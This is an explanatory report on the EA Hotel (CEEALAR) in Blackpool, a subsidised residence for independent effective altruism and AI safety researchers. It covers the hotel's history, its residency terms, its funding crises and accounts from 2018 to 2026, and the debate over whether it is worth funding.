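# Low-cost residential hubs for independent effective altruism and AI safety researchers

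## The Blackpool hotel and how a stay there works

The EA Hotel is a residential centre in Blackpool, a seaside resort in north-west England, for people who study or do research independently. It offers them free or subsidised lodging, food and workspace. Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the effective altruism movement, opened it in 2018. A charity, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), now runs it, though people still use the old name. About 15 to 20 people live there at a time, and most work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence.

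Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to work out where time and money do the most good. It took shape about fifteen years ago and has no leader, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Its causes range from global poverty and animal welfare to the dangers of AI. AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, through technical research, policy and campaigning. Most people in the field work for a university, a company or an institute. Independent researchers have no employer and live on savings, grants or subsidies.

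Newcomers often need months of unpaid study, or a finished piece of work, before an employer or funder will take them seriously, and they need somewhere to live in the meantime. The organisations they hope to join are mostly in expensive cities. Around the start of 2019, the EA Hotel wrote that London and the San Francisco Bay Area were good places to find contacts and capital, but that the cost of living there pushed many people into safe, short-term choices. Members of the movement had talked for years about moving to a cheap town together, but no project had started. In Colbourn's view, the hard part was always getting people to move. He bought a building before inviting them.

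### The building

By the end of 2017 Colbourn had made money on cryptocurrency, and he spent some of it on a hotel in Blackpool. The EA Hotel attributed the town's low prices to a mixture of fashion and planning policy. Blackpool was a popular resort until foreign holidays became cheap. The council wanted to protect the town's main source of income, so many hotels never got permission to become ordinary housing. This left large buildings empty, with few possible uses and few buyers. Colbourn guessed that property in declining northern towns might cost a tenth of what it did in London. The planning rules also required his building to remain a public hotel, at least nominally. He responded by not advertising, setting the public price at the top of the local market and keeping a "No Vacancies" sign in the window.

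Colbourn put the purchase price at £130,000, while a press report gave £100,000. His figure is better sourced, since he was the buyer and gave it while setting up the hotel. It also fits his estimate of about £7,500 a bedroom, which comes to £127,500 for 17 bedrooms. An owner who wanted a 7% yearly return on £130,000 would need £9,100 a year, or about £45 a month from each room. Rent at that level was less than a fifth of the cost of keeping a resident, so an even cheaper building would have saved little.

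The hotel had 17 bedrooms, one fewer than the seller had advertised, because the numbering skipped 13. Twelve had their own shower rooms, and most of the 17 were doubles or twins, so the hotel could sleep 35 people if they shared. Colbourn planned to use the 40-seat bar, 32-seat dining room and small lounge downstairs for work, meals and the occasional workshop or retreat. The beach was a two-minute walk away. He conceded that the town was dull outside the holiday season, but thought that this might suit people who wanted to concentrate. He chose Britain because he had personal ties there and wanted the project within reach, though parts of South-East Asia would have been as cheap, with better weather. CEEALAR says the journey now takes 60 to 90 minutes from Manchester or Liverpool and four hours from London.

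### The offer of 2018

Under Colbourn's original terms, a resident could live at the hotel free for up to two years. The offer covered a room with a desk, vegan meals, cleaning and laundry, plus £30 a week for a phone, clothes, travel and similar expenses. A paid manager would live on site and run the house with part-time help. Colbourn expected each resident to gain one or two hours a day by not having to shop, cook or do housework. Eligible work included self-study in economics or programming, writing up desk research, and starting a company, including a commercial one whose founder planned to give the profits away.

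In return, residents made a one-sentence promise to work towards doing as much good as they could during their stay. They did not have to submit a detailed grant application, and their work did not have to repay its cost. Colbourn considered further checks, such as a one-page progress report every three months and a three-month probation period, but did not commit to them. He wanted four of five trustees to approve any free stay longer than a month. He thought two years was long enough for someone to get deep into a subject without worrying about the next move, and short enough to discourage freeloading.

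He said the light paperwork was fair only as long as few people applied. He expected few people to apply to stay in Blackpool, but said he would reconsider if demand exceeded the number of rooms.

The EA Hotel filled up within about six months. Around the start of 2019 every room was taken, and it could offer newcomers only dormitory beds until the end of March. By then the managers were choosing among applicants, and they raised the minimum bar for expected impact as vacancies fell. They also asked each resident to meet one-to-one every week, partly to keep people accountable for their work. Residents still received free board and housekeeping, along with a stipend.

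Colbourn preferred adding beds to raising the bar for admission, because he did not want the hotel to become as exclusive as other sources of EA money. The derelict hotel next door was on sale for £50,000 to £55,000, needed about £20,000 of initial repairs and had space for another 15 people. A door through the shared wall would let the two buildings share a kitchen, laundry and staff. One reader of the appeal wanted a careful comparison between growth in Blackpool and similar houses in other countries before the hotel expanded. The managers hoped to expand further, and calculated that the vacant and half-empty hotels on their street alone could house more than 300 people.

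The expansion next door went ahead, and CEEALAR put the growth in capacity since 2018 at 70%. The number of residents has changed much less. It was about 20 around the start of 2019. CEEALAR's *Applications open*, a later call for residents, gave a typical range of 12 to 20 subsidised residents at a time, and in November 2025 CEEALAR again gave a figure of about 20. Some of the added space may have relieved the crowding, and some serves visiting groups. By May 2025, CEEALAR was offering a venue, beds and catering for events of up to 20 people.

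### From hotel to charity

Colbourn had planned from the beginning to hand the project to a charity. He wanted more than one person to pay for it, for stability and accountability, and a charity would avoid tax on the investment gains he was spending. He chose a charitable incorporated organisation, an English legal form, in the version whose only members are its trustees. CEEALAR's *About us* gives its registration number in England and Wales as 1189768.

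The name changed during the application, some time between early 2019 and the middle of 2021. CEEALAR explained that "Hotel" suggested a for-profit business, and the founders wanted a name that made the charitable purpose obvious. Supporters congratulated them on the registration but complained about the acronym. Several proposed "Athena Centre", after the building, which kept its own name, the Athena Hotel. Doubts about the new name lasted. *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists a June 2021 question in which the charity asked readers what it should be called. It kept the name, and still adds "EA Hotel" in brackets when it wants people to recognise it.

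Charitable status also led the hotel to stop subsidising people who were "earning to give", meaning taking well-paid work or building a profitable company in order to donate the income. Colbourn had included them in 2018. The later call for residents was narrower still and described the charity's purpose as more and better talent for work on global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide disaster, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control of an AI system.

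Colbourn directed the hotel unpaid for its first seven years, close to full-time for the first year or so and part-time after that. He wrote in *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* that he was leaving to put more of his effort into slowing, pausing or stopping the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). The charity advertised for a successor to start in May 2025 and chose Attila Ujvari, who took over that summer as its first paid, full-time executive director. Ujvari grew up in Hungary and spent 16 years in the United States. He had led healthcare and personnel teams for the US Army, and later worked in operations, product management, a youth charity and start-up mentoring. Colbourn stayed on as chair of the trustees. CEEALAR announced that Ujvari would professionalise its finance, staffing and computer systems and turn the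 residence into an "impact incubator", with more mentoring and more attention to results.

### The terms in 2026

CEEALAR now takes two kinds of resident. Grantees live there free or at a subsidised rate if their work fits the charity's purposes. Patrons pay the full rate, which helps to cover the grantees' costs. Under the September 2025 terms, patrons did not have to work on the charity's causes. The table compares the original offer with the terms CEEALAR published in September 2025 and those on its site in April 2026.

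| | 2018 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stay | up to two years | up to 90 days | up to six weeks |
| Extensions | past two years in exceptional cases | up to 90 days each | up to three months each |
| Longest total stay | two years as a rule | 12 months | 12 months |
| Price for a grantee | free | subsidised, free in some cases | £0–900 a month |
| Price for other guests | cost price or a mark-up | from £30 a night | from £30 a night |
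| Stipend | £30 a week | for some, on application | for some, according to need |

The maximum stay was halved before the end of Ujvari's first year. In 2026, the first stay was cut to less than half its previous length, so a grantee who wants to spend a year in Blackpool has to persuade the staff several times to extend the stay. The staff judge each request on the resident's progress, contribution to the community and continued fit with the charity's strategy.

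The sliding scale is not entirely new. In *AI Winter Season at EA Hotel*, from September 2024, CEEALAR invited people to pay what they could and promised to cover the whole cost where necessary. But the top of the new scale is high. A grantee who pays the maximum of £30 a night pays £900 for thirty nights, the same as a patron on the lowest rate.

An application takes 30 to 60 minutes. Applicants describe their project, their timetable and why a stay in Blackpool would make a difference. The staff require no credentials. They look for self-directed people who know what they are working on and why it matters, will take part in the life of the house and could not easily get the same time, company or resources elsewhere. The work should bear on AI safety, other global catastrophic risks or longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions.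 Most applicants hear back in 7 to 14 days. The staff may wait until eight weeks before the proposed arrival to decide, so they can assemble groups who will work well together. Applicants who need an earlier answer can ask for one.

Residents have a private bedroom or share with one other person, and everyone can use the common workspaces, kitchen and fast internet. CEEALAR provides vegan food but no longer offers the full hotel service of 2018. Residents help themselves to breakfast and lunch and take turns cooking a communal dinner. Organised activities are optional. Most grantees from abroad come without a visa or on a standard visitor visa, and CEEALAR writes supporting letters on request. Everyone must complete a survey on leaving, with separate versions for grantees and patrons, and CEEALAR advises residents to prepare for it throughout their stay. In 2018 Colbourn asked for a pledge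 at the start of a stay and had not decided whether to ask for a report afterwards.

The hotel is very probably still open at the end of 2026 and taking residents on the terms offered in April. Its future was uncertain in November 2025, when CEEALAR had money for about four more months and the nineteenth-century roof was at risk of collapse. That period ended around March 2026, but the charity was inviting applications in April, and *Grantee Residency*, a listing on a website of the wider movement, gave the same terms in May. The most recent evidence is *AISafety.com Hackathon 2026*, an invitation from the team behind an online hub of AI safety resources to spend 17 to 20 September at the hotel, with free beds and meals. The organisers described the other residents as working mostly on AI safety. The invitation does not prove that the event took place, but the organisers expected the hotel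 to be open in September, and CEEALAR has published no notice of closure.

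## Who has paid for the hotel, 2018 to 2026

In November 2025, the hotel's managers warned supporters for the third time that it might soon run out of money. They had made similar appeals in autumn 2019 and November 2023. Colbourn paid for the building and the first months of operation, individual donors kept the project going through 2019, and foundations later became the main source of income. The foundation grants whose length is known lasted a year or less, so the managers measured the hotel's finances mostly by its runway, meaning how long it could operate on the money it had.

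### Colbourn's money and the appeals of 2019

At the start of 2019 the EA Hotel was spending about £10,000 a month on some 20 residents and had enough money to last until May. That January it began its first public fundraiser, with a series of posts on the EA Forum and a GoFundMe page. The lower of its two targets, £130,000, would have extended its funding to 18 months. The higher, £300,000, would also have paid for the expansion next door.

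One reader asked the managers to raise money for running costs and expansion separately. Colbourn replied that this would make little difference in practice, because if donors paid the running costs, he would be more likely to spend his own money on the building next door, and vice versa. When that building came up for auction later in the year, he bought it himself for £47,000.

That sum would have kept the hotel open for about eight months at that autumn's rate of spending. Gregory Lewis, a commenter on the Forum, questioned the purchase when the hotel had few reserves. Colbourn answered that he had used none of the hotel's money and that the property might rise in value even if the hotel failed. He accepted that donating the money might have done more good, and said he had been too optimistic about other funders.

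By early November 2019, more than 50 people besides Colbourn had given a total of about £36,000, CEEALAR reported in a comment under its appeal. This was just over a quarter of the lower target. The hotel's costs by then averaged about £5,700 a month, so the donations would have covered six months, roughly the time between May, when the original funding ran out, and the autumn emergency.

The EA Hotel (2019) announced that emergency in the post *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5: Out of runway!* The managers had planned to wait until December, when many supporters of effective altruism decide on their yearly donations, but they could no longer afford to. They had budgeted £5,000 a month and spent £5,700. Colbourn told readers that he had considered paying the difference himself to hide the mistake. The overspend came to only about £3,500 over five months, less than three weeks' costs, which even a small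 reserve could have covered.

Colbourn warned that he would probably have to tell residents to start paying rent or leave from 1 December. He feared a "death spiral" in which each departure would raise the cost per person and drive more people out. Several readers responded with gifts of around $1,000 each. By 5 November the hotel had received about £9,500 in donations and £4,000 in overdue payments from residents. The managers also lowered their estimate of monthly costs to £5,100. The hotel now had enough money to last until the beginning of February 2020.

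The hotel had less success with institutions. EA Grants, a programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, declined to pay its general costs because of concerns about its management. Nicole Ross, who assessed the application, offered to consider paying towards a project and community manager if the hotel found operating money elsewhere. The hotel found enough for a few months and began hiring, but by then the Centre was winding down EA Grants and the grant was no longer possible. The hotel's managers were also talking to the Long-Term Future Fund, another effective altruism grant-maker. Colbourn was optimistic when he bought the building next door, in large part because of an encouraging exchange with one of the fund's managers. The fund apparently gave nothing, since the hotel's trustees later named only two other foundations as donors up to 2022.

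The hotel was also not yet a charity, so donors could not claim tax relief, and some were waiting to give until they could. The managers looked for an existing non-profit to hold donations for them, but the organisations they approached could only have released the money once the hotel was a non-profit itself.

Colbourn offered donors the right to name a bedroom for £500 a month for at least a year, and suggested a seat on the board for a large donor who shared the hotel's values. He did not want to charge residents by default, which he compared to saving a scholarship by asking its recipients to pay. The hotel asked only people with an income, or with more than two years' savings, to cover the cost of their stay, and trusted them to be honest about it. Colbourn hoped that within two to five years, former residents would support the hotel by donating more than their own stays had cost. That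 had not happened six years later, when the charity got only 16% of its budget from non-institutional sources of every kind. By 2026 it was charging some of its grantees.

### The pandemic and the first foundation grants

The hotel's finances are least documented after February 2020. The charity registered on 3 June 2020. In the year to October 2021, less than two years after the hotel's three-month reprieve, the charity's income was £214,224 and its spending £211,632, according to the Charity Commission for England and Wales (*Financial history Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*).

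The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, provided part of the money. The EA Forum's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* puts SFF's support at over $80,000 (about £60,000 at 2021 exchange rates) by June 2022 and cites the fund's announcement for the first half of 2021. Even if all of this money arrived in the year to October 2021, it made up less than a third of the charity's income that year. Colbourn and other individuals probably gave much of the rest, but the yearly totals do not list donors separately.

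In an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors publicly fund projects, CEEALAR (2024) said that perhaps its most notable achievement was surviving the pandemic and quickly returning to growth. The managers wrote that the disruption had led to staff turnover and made them lose touch with many former residents. This probably made fundraising harder, because the charity hoped to live on donations from former residents.

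Money ran short again in early 2022. The *Annual Report 2021/22* (CEEALAR's trustees, 2023) says that reserves fell below their six-month target before a significant grant arrived in May. It lists two foundations as supporters to date, SFF and the FTX Future Fund, which was financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The charity received £99,306 in grants and £55,341 in donations in 2021/22. Most of the grant money probably came from the Future Fund, because the trustees dated SFF's second grant to the following year.

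FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the Future Fund collapsed with it. The trustees condemned Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, and reported the matter to the Charity Commission as a serious incident. They planned to spend six years watching for developments that affected their grant, and then assume the money was safe. The hotel had lost one of its two foundation donors, and SFF became its largest source of income.

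### The failed application of 2023 and the rescue of 2024

In August 2023 the trustees had enough money for six months and expected significant grants within a couple of months. SFF then turned the hotel down in its next funding round. In November CEEALAR (2023) announced that it had less than four months of funding left and that its existence was at risk.

Colbourn offered to match donations of up to £25,000. If others gave the full amount, the combined £50,000 would keep the hotel open until the end of May 2024 and give it time to apply for another grant. This is consistent with the charity's accounts, which show that it spent about £16,300 a month over the previous year. At that rate, £50,000 would last about three months.

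A reader asked what Colbourn would do if donors did not use up the match. He replied that there was a 90% chance he would still pay enough to reach May, though he would be more reluctant without evidence that other people valued the hotel. A £100 donation therefore probably did not bring in an extra £100 from Colbourn. He said he had also offered the match because he did not want to be the only person who thought the hotel worth funding.

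Former residents and other supporters gave enough to fund the hotel for several more months. Current residents took over some daily chores so that the staff could look for grants, and more experienced members of the movement advised the staff on explaining the project's value to funders. When the hotel had just over a month of runway left, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made an emergency grant that covered the rest of 2024, as CEEALAR later told its supporters. This was almost certainly the significant grant that the trustees dated to April. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that serve the movement itself, then funded another full year. The hotel now had about 18 months of runway and could accept residents up to the end of 2025.

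CEEALAR did not give the size of either grant in its announcement. It also said it would shift its recruitment and events towards AI safety from September to December 2024. The grants were not the only possible reason, since the hotel had always housed people working on that subject. But Sasha Cooper, a former trustee, later accepted that the charity would have to follow the funding to some degree, and its managers agreed that they needed to consider what funders would support.

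Small donations made little difference to the total. The charity sought $145,000 on Manifund to extend its runway and improve the building. It raised $2,376, including $1,050 from Austin Chen of Manifund, who disclosed that Colbourn had earlier invested in Manifold, a related company. An undated fundraiser on Every.org, an American donation site, brought in $930 from five supporters, according to its page, *CEEALAR*. The page allows Americans to claim tax relief through a charity in Maryland. Renting the building to outside groups did not bring in much either, because CEEALAR let them pay what they could.

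### The charity's accounts

The table gives income and spending from the charity's filings, and the trustees' estimates of how long its reserves at the end of each year would have lasted.

| Year to 31 October | Income | Spending | Difference | Reserves at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £214,224 | £211,632 | +£2,592 | unknown |
| 2022 | £154,646 | £132,763 | +£21,883 | 6 months |
| 2023 | £184,507 | £196,162 | −£11,655 | 4 months |
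| 2024 | £284,498 | £165,577 | +£118,921 | 12 months |

Over the four years the charity took in about £838,000 and spent about £706,000. Spending exceeded income in only one year, by less than a month's costs. Its repeated emergencies therefore came from the timing of its income rather than from a large, lasting deficit. Wages, heating and repairs fell due all year, while most of the money arrived in one or two large payments. The trustees said this made it hard to keep reserves stable. They aimed for at least six months' reserves and preferably twelve, but reserves fell below six months at some point in each of the three years to October 2024.

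Spending in 2022 was low partly because the hotel accepted no new grantees from mid-May to the end of July, during building work. In 2023, wages rose by 46% to £83,469, or 43% of all spending. Light, power and heating rose by 54% to £21,828, and repairs cost another £22,056. Stipends came to only £2,994. Most of these costs would remain if some bedrooms were empty, so the managers could not save much money by taking fewer residents.

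Even so, a shortage of money left bedrooms empty. Grantees filled 56% of the available places in the year to October 2024, against a target of 80%, and the trustees attributed the shortfall partly to low funds earlier in the year. Managers who did not know whether the hotel would be open in three months could hardly promise anyone a room for the summer. Each emergency reduced the number of people the hotel helped, which weakened the record it could show to the next funder.

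The accounts also show how far the charity still depended on people close to it. At the end of October 2023 it had £68,821 in the bank and owed £89,649, repayable within a year, on a "directors' loan account". It had owed the same amount a year earlier. If the lender had asked for repayment, the charity could not have paid from its cash, and its four months of reserves would have disappeared. The accounts do not name the lender, but it was probably Colbourn, the director and the hotel's main backer. In their reports for both years the trustees wrote that the charity had no debts. They may have assumed that nobody would ever ask for the money back.

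Colbourn also gave property. He oversaw the renovation of the hotel next door, which finished in spring 2023, and had donated the building to the charity by August 2024. The charity already had a building worth £135,000 on its books, close to the £130,000 he had paid for the original hotel in 2018. It had recorded the whole value as a revaluation gain, with no purchase cost, which suggests that this building was also a gift. He had paid £177,000 for the two buildings, before renovation. He was also the person most likely to step in when a grant failed to arrive, so the charity could run on small reserves for as long as he was willing to do that.

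An independent examiner, whose check is less thorough than a full audit, reported no material concerns about the accounts for 2022, 2023 or 2024. The trustees described a weakness in their controls. Their bank required two people to approve a large payment, but one person could avoid this by splitting the payment into smaller ones. The trustees had already changed banks to fix an earlier version of the problem, and could not find a bank that offered the controls they wanted.

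### The roof appeal of November 2025

At the end of August 2025, the trustees thought the charity's finances were in good shape. It had received another significant grant earlier that year, from a funder they did not name, and had enough money to last until about mid-2026. Less than three months later, Colbourn estimated that the money would last about four more months, until around March 2026.

Higher spending could explain most of the difference. In the year to October 2024 the charity spent about £13,800 a month, so ten months would cost £138,000. If it had £138,000 at the end of August and kept spending at that rate, it would have had a little over £100,000 by mid-November. The 2026 budget was £270,000, or £22,500 a month, and at that rate £100,000 would last four to five months. These balances are estimates because Colbourn did not give a cash balance, and the real reason may be different.

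The new budget was 63% higher than spending in the last year with published accounts, and was meant to cover normal operations, structured programmes and more capacity. Colbourn had been an unpaid director. After he left the post, the charity had to pay a full-time director, which increased the amount other donors had to give each year.

The most urgent request was for £30,000 to repair the roof. Paying for this from reserves would have shortened the remaining runway by about a third at the new rate of spending. In the Manifund appeal, the managers had ranked a funding shortfall as by far the most likely way for the project to fail. They had ranked a long closure for major repairs second because the buildings were old.

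Colbourn also wrote that the charity was short £330,000 ($430,000) for 2026, or about 90% of its projected budget. These figures are inconsistent, because the entire budget was £270,000, and 90% of that is £243,000. Adding the roof would bring the total need to £300,000 at most. The shortfall might have included other costs, such as building up reserves, but it would then be 90% of a budget of about £367,000, which does not appear in the appeal.

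The most likely explanation is that someone confused pounds with dollars. Colbourn gave the budget as £270,000, or $355,000, and $330,000 is 93% of the dollar figure. Someone may have put a pound sign in front of a $330,000 gap, then converted it to dollars again to get $430,000. In that case, the charity needed about £250,000.

The charity aimed to have at least 18 months of reserves by December 2026, a commitment of several years from at least one major funder, and 30% of its budget from non-institutional sources such as former residents, patrons and hackathon sponsors. At the new rate of spending, 18 months of reserves would come to £405,000. To cover its spending in 2026 and end the year with that much in reserve, the charity would have had to raise more than twice its highest recorded yearly income.

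In February 2026, a few weeks before its stated runway would have ended, the hotel hosted a weekend retreat for people who raise money for effective charities. The invitation, *Effective Giving Organiser Retreat*, gave the dates as 6 to 9 February. According to *Effective giving organiser retreat reflections* (2026), the organiser, Kes, had already been thinking of donating to the hotel and asked it to run the event in return for about £1,000. The staff told Kes their plans for the coming months, but Kes did not publish them.

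It is unclear how much the appeal raised, whether the charity repaired the roof and who paid for most of 2026. The hotel very probably stayed open until at least September, about six months after its stated runway would have ended. Running it for six months would cost about £83,000 at the 2023/24 rate and £135,000 at the rate in the new budget. Donations of that size from the public would have been unusual for the hotel, so the money more likely came from a new foundation grant or more help from Colbourn, perhaps combined with lower spending and higher fees from residents. English charities must file accounts within ten months of the end of their financial year, so the accounts covering the months after the appeal are due by the end of August 2027. The Charity Commission recorded CEEALAR's last set as 19 days late.

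## The arguments for and against funding the hotel

Every foundation and donor that considered funding the hotel had to judge much the same argument, which Colbourn made when he invited people to Blackpool in 2018 and which CEEALAR still mostly uses. The argument is that living costs keep some capable people from doing useful work, and that funders turn a number of them away because their ability is hard to see on paper. If housing them is cheap enough, one large success will justify the money spent on everyone, even if most residents achieve little. Critics, including some who liked the idea of the hotel, have disputed each of these steps.

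### The supporters' case

Colbourn had himself lost time to menial jobs that he took only to get by, and he thought this was especially wasteful when it happened to talented people who wanted to work on important problems. Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in the movement, took up the idea in a review that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) released in audio that August. He wrote that effective altruism was centred in San Francisco, although people could do most of the research online from anywhere. Large charities accepted the expense of being there in exchange for access to funders, but it was a serious problem for small independent projects.

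Funders usually judge applicants by their legibility, meaning how easily a stranger can assess them from credentials and past work. CEEALAR (2025) called this sensible but argued that it filters out founders with very early projects, people changing careers, and researchers whose ideas do not fit existing categories. Many of them never apply because they expect to be refused. In 2018 supporters pointed to EA Grants, which had accepted 33 of 722 applications. The hotel's first long-term resident doubted that anyone could reliably pick the best 33 from that many. He was teaching himself machine learning and did not think any funder would pay for it.

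A rejection rate of 95% does not show how many of the rejected projects were good. Jonas Vollmer, who had helped build the Effective Altruism Foundation, guessed that perhaps half the applicants knew little about effective altruism and that some of the others did not deserve funding. Colbourn thought funders were by then rejecting good people more often than they were accepting bad ones. Neither had data on what the rejected applicants went on to do.

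The hotel's low costs were meant to limit the money lost to such mistakes. Colbourn estimated that a resident would cost £5,700 a year and might otherwise have earned a salary and given a couple of thousand pounds to charity. A year in Blackpool therefore had to do more good than a donation of nearly £8,000 to a highly effective charity. He did not expect every resident to do that much good. He described the hotel as hits-based giving, which means funding many uncertain projects in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the rest.

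Colbourn's model was the Chelsea Hotel in New York, where many artists lived without paying rent. He wrote that its guests had produced art worth billions of dollars, and that painters had given the hotel pictures that later became valuable. He hoped that a company founded in Blackpool might give the EA Hotel some shares. The comparison is weak evidence, because people remember the guests who became famous and cannot know what they would have made elsewhere. The Chelsea's artists also lived in the same city as the galleries and buyers, and Blackpool has no equivalent for AI researchers.

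By 2024 CEEALAR had developed the argument into a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how a charity expects its work to produce results. The hotel would choose people early in their careers who had achievements in another field or already worked on global catastrophic risks, and give them lodging, company and support. CEEALAR expected them to learn faster, finish more work and make contacts, then move into jobs or projects that reduced those risks. It put the cost of a six-month stay at $4,500 and compared this with a $45,000 investment in one person, which would cover stays for ten people.

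Under the theory of change, most of the benefit comes after the stay. Colbourn had also called the hotel a stepping stone, but his test compared a year's cost with a year's output. In 2023 CEEALAR told a questioner on Manifund that residents have most of their impact through the work they do after leaving. This is plausible for people who come to study, but it makes the hotel harder to assess, because a donor has to wait years for results and then separate the effect of a few months in Blackpool from everything else in a person's career.

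### Why not just give people the money?

Colbourn answered this question in his first proposal. A frugal person in London might need £15,000 a year, so the same money would support someone there for about a third as long as in Blackpool. Hotel residents would also save time on cooking and cleaning. He concluded that a Londoner would have to be about four times as productive as the average resident for a cash grant to be the better deal.

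That was too favorable to the hotel. The two yearly costs differ by a factor of 2.6. If a resident gained two working hours on top of an eight-hour day, the costs per hour worked would differ by a factor of about 3.3.

His answer also does not apply to someone who can live just as cheaply elsewhere, for example in South-East Asia. Colbourn accepted this and said that, to be consistent, he should offer grants to those people too, though a funder would have to trust them or check their bank statements to know that they were living on so little. By spring 2019 nobody had taken up the offer. For anyone with a cheap alternative, the hotel's remaining advantage over cash is the company of people doing similar work, who can offer advice, contacts and motivation.

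### The argument from staged support

A hotel can also support people in stages. Sasha Cooper, the former trustee, argued under CEEALAR's Manifund appeal that a funder who pays a lump sum has little influence afterwards, while the hotel's staff can watch the work, help when it goes badly and make further support conditional. This lets them take more chances on whom they admit. CEEALAR adds that the staff see what residents finish and also how they think, work with others and respond to setbacks. The staff can offer short first stays and ask for evidence before extending them.

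An example with invented numbers shows how much this could save. Suppose ten people each stay at the hotel for 12 months. They use 120 resident-months, each being one person's stay for one month. Now suppose the ten come for six weeks, or 1.5 months, and the staff keep three of them for the other 10.5 months. The trials use 15 resident-months and the longer stays use 31.5, a total of 46.5. With 120 resident-months, the hotel could have tried about 26 people and kept about eight.

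The saving is useful only if the staff can tell after six weeks who should stay. Suppose that exactly one of the ten would produce a major success, and would need the full year. Staff who chose three people at random would keep that person 30% of the time. Each success would then take an average of 155 resident-months, more than if the hotel had kept everyone. Staged support takes fewer resident-months per success than keeping everyone only if the staff keep the right person at least 39% of the time. At 80%, each success would take 58 resident-months.

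Six weeks may be enough to see whether someone works hard, thinks clearly and gets on with other people, but it is a short time to judge a research idea, especially for staff who do not know the subject. Early in 2019 a critic of the hotel conceded that its first eight months proved little, because many good projects take longer to show results and few doctoral students would want the public to judge their first six months. This is a fair defence of the hotel, but it also counts against a six-week trial.

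The saving from ending stays early also depends on demand, because most of the hotel's costs remain when a room is empty. In a year like 2023/24, when many places were unfilled, the saving would often have been small.

### Who would come to Blackpool?

The main objection, raised by Vollmer in 2018, was that the hotel might attract mainly people whose work the movement considered weaker. Vollmer reasoned that most students had to live near their universities, and that founders of excellent projects could probably find a donor to support them in London, Oxford or San Francisco. This is a form of adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people with the fewest alternatives. Vollmer was not confident that it would happen, but thought the risk was real unless experienced people ran the hotel.

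The first long-term resident replied that by this reasoning, nobody should fund anything another funder had refused. The reasoning also relied on residents having applied elsewhere, and he had not. Other supporters saw moving to Blackpool as a useful filter, since only committed people would do it. The early-2019 critic agreed that moving showed commitment but cared more about signs of exceptional ability, because many of the movement's projects are difficult even for highly motivated people.

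In *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel* (2019), a future resident asked whether £60,000 would do more good paying one researcher who had passed an EA organisation's hiring process or supporting ten residents who had not. The £60,000 salary was a guess, and each resident cost about £6,000. The two options do equal good if each resident has a 10% chance of being as good as the employed researcher and otherwise produces nothing. Above 10%, the hotel does more good, provided the weaker projects do no harm.

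Peter McCluskey, a donor who also invested in start-ups, won the prize with 33 votes. He would fund the one researcher if the ten were chosen at random. As an investor, he had once backed anyone with a good idea, but he did badly and learned to look for unusually competent founders. Among new charities, he expected the top 5% to be more than ten times as valuable as the average. If people differ as much as charities do, one person in the top 5% is worth more than ten average residents. McCluskey thought the hotel might attract better people than a random draw would, but he could as easily imagine it attracting worse ones.

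McCluskey also distrusted the hotel's emphasis on cheap rent, because the people whose judgement he most respected treated rent as a minor expense. An employee of Founders Pledge, a London charity, replied that hardly anyone in the office there would agree. Another commenter pointed out that McCluskey's examples of excellent researchers were late in their careers and could easily raise money. McCluskey replied that he had formed his own impression of some people and backed them when they had almost no track record.

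That left open whether donors should choose residents themselves. A commenter called Moses liked the hotel but would want to tie a donation to particular people, and the published guest list gave only a short paragraph on each. Aaron Gertler, who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, suggested that a donor could pick the best project on the list and pay that person directly. Colbourn compared a gift to the hotel with an investment in a venture capital fund, whose investors don't have to choose each company. The analogy works only if the people running the hotel choose residents well, and in 2019 donors had little evidence about whether they did.

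At the time, the managers were designing a stricter filter, based partly on Vollmer's suggestions. They would score each project from −5 to +5 on a logarithmic scale, on which +1 meant as much good as giving the money to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. Applicants would need at least +1, and this minimum would rise as rooms filled. Residents whose score fell below the minimum would have three months to improve or change direction. A project that passed could still be a poor choice for a foundation, which has to compare it with the other projects it could fund.

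Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, argued against raising the bar very far. He valued the hotel as a safety net for people who took risks, such as those who had just failed at a project or had criticised powerful people in the movement. If they could not be confident of getting a room, the hotel would give them little security. Vollmer wanted only gradual improvements and thought the bar should remain considerably lower than the Long-Term Future Fund's.

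Vollmer worried more about harm. He thought the first bad project in a field could do more damage than another good project could repair, and gave the example of a clumsy political protest for AI regulation. The future resident who offered the prize replied that people can usually avoid such mistakes once someone points them out, and that residents had housemates who could do so. Vollmer answered that people often ignore criticism because they have already put in too much work or do not want to lose face.

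### Distance, advice and low standards

The second part of Vollmer's objection was about Blackpool itself. He would rather create $100,000 of benefit at a cost of $25,000 than $50,000 of benefit at a cost of $4,000. The cheaper project returns $12.50 for each dollar and the expensive one returns $4, but the expensive one leaves a net gain of $75,000, compared with $46,000. A donor short of money should prefer the cheaper project. If good people are harder to find than money, it makes sense to put each of them where they can do the most, even if that costs more. Vollmer thought good people were the scarcer resource in the movement in 2018, and that meeting the right people in a major city would often make up for the rent.

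Colbourn answered that cheaper work could still match or exceed the movement's average return per pound. In 2023 CEEALAR added that many residents came from other parts of the world, so staying in Blackpool brought them much closer to London and Oxford. David Moss, who had lived in the town for just over a year, preferred it to London even apart from the cost. CEEALAR's reply is persuasive for people who would otherwise work alone in a country with few contacts, but it does not apply to the person Vollmer had in mind, who could get a grant to live in London.

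Another critic, commenting in the 2019 discussion *Why is the EA Hotel having trouble fundraising*, thought residents needed better supervision. The critic argued that people do better work when they get frequent, expert advice, but that hotel residents worked on very different projects and their housemates had reasons to be kind. The critic thought most residents would learn more in a job or a formal course.

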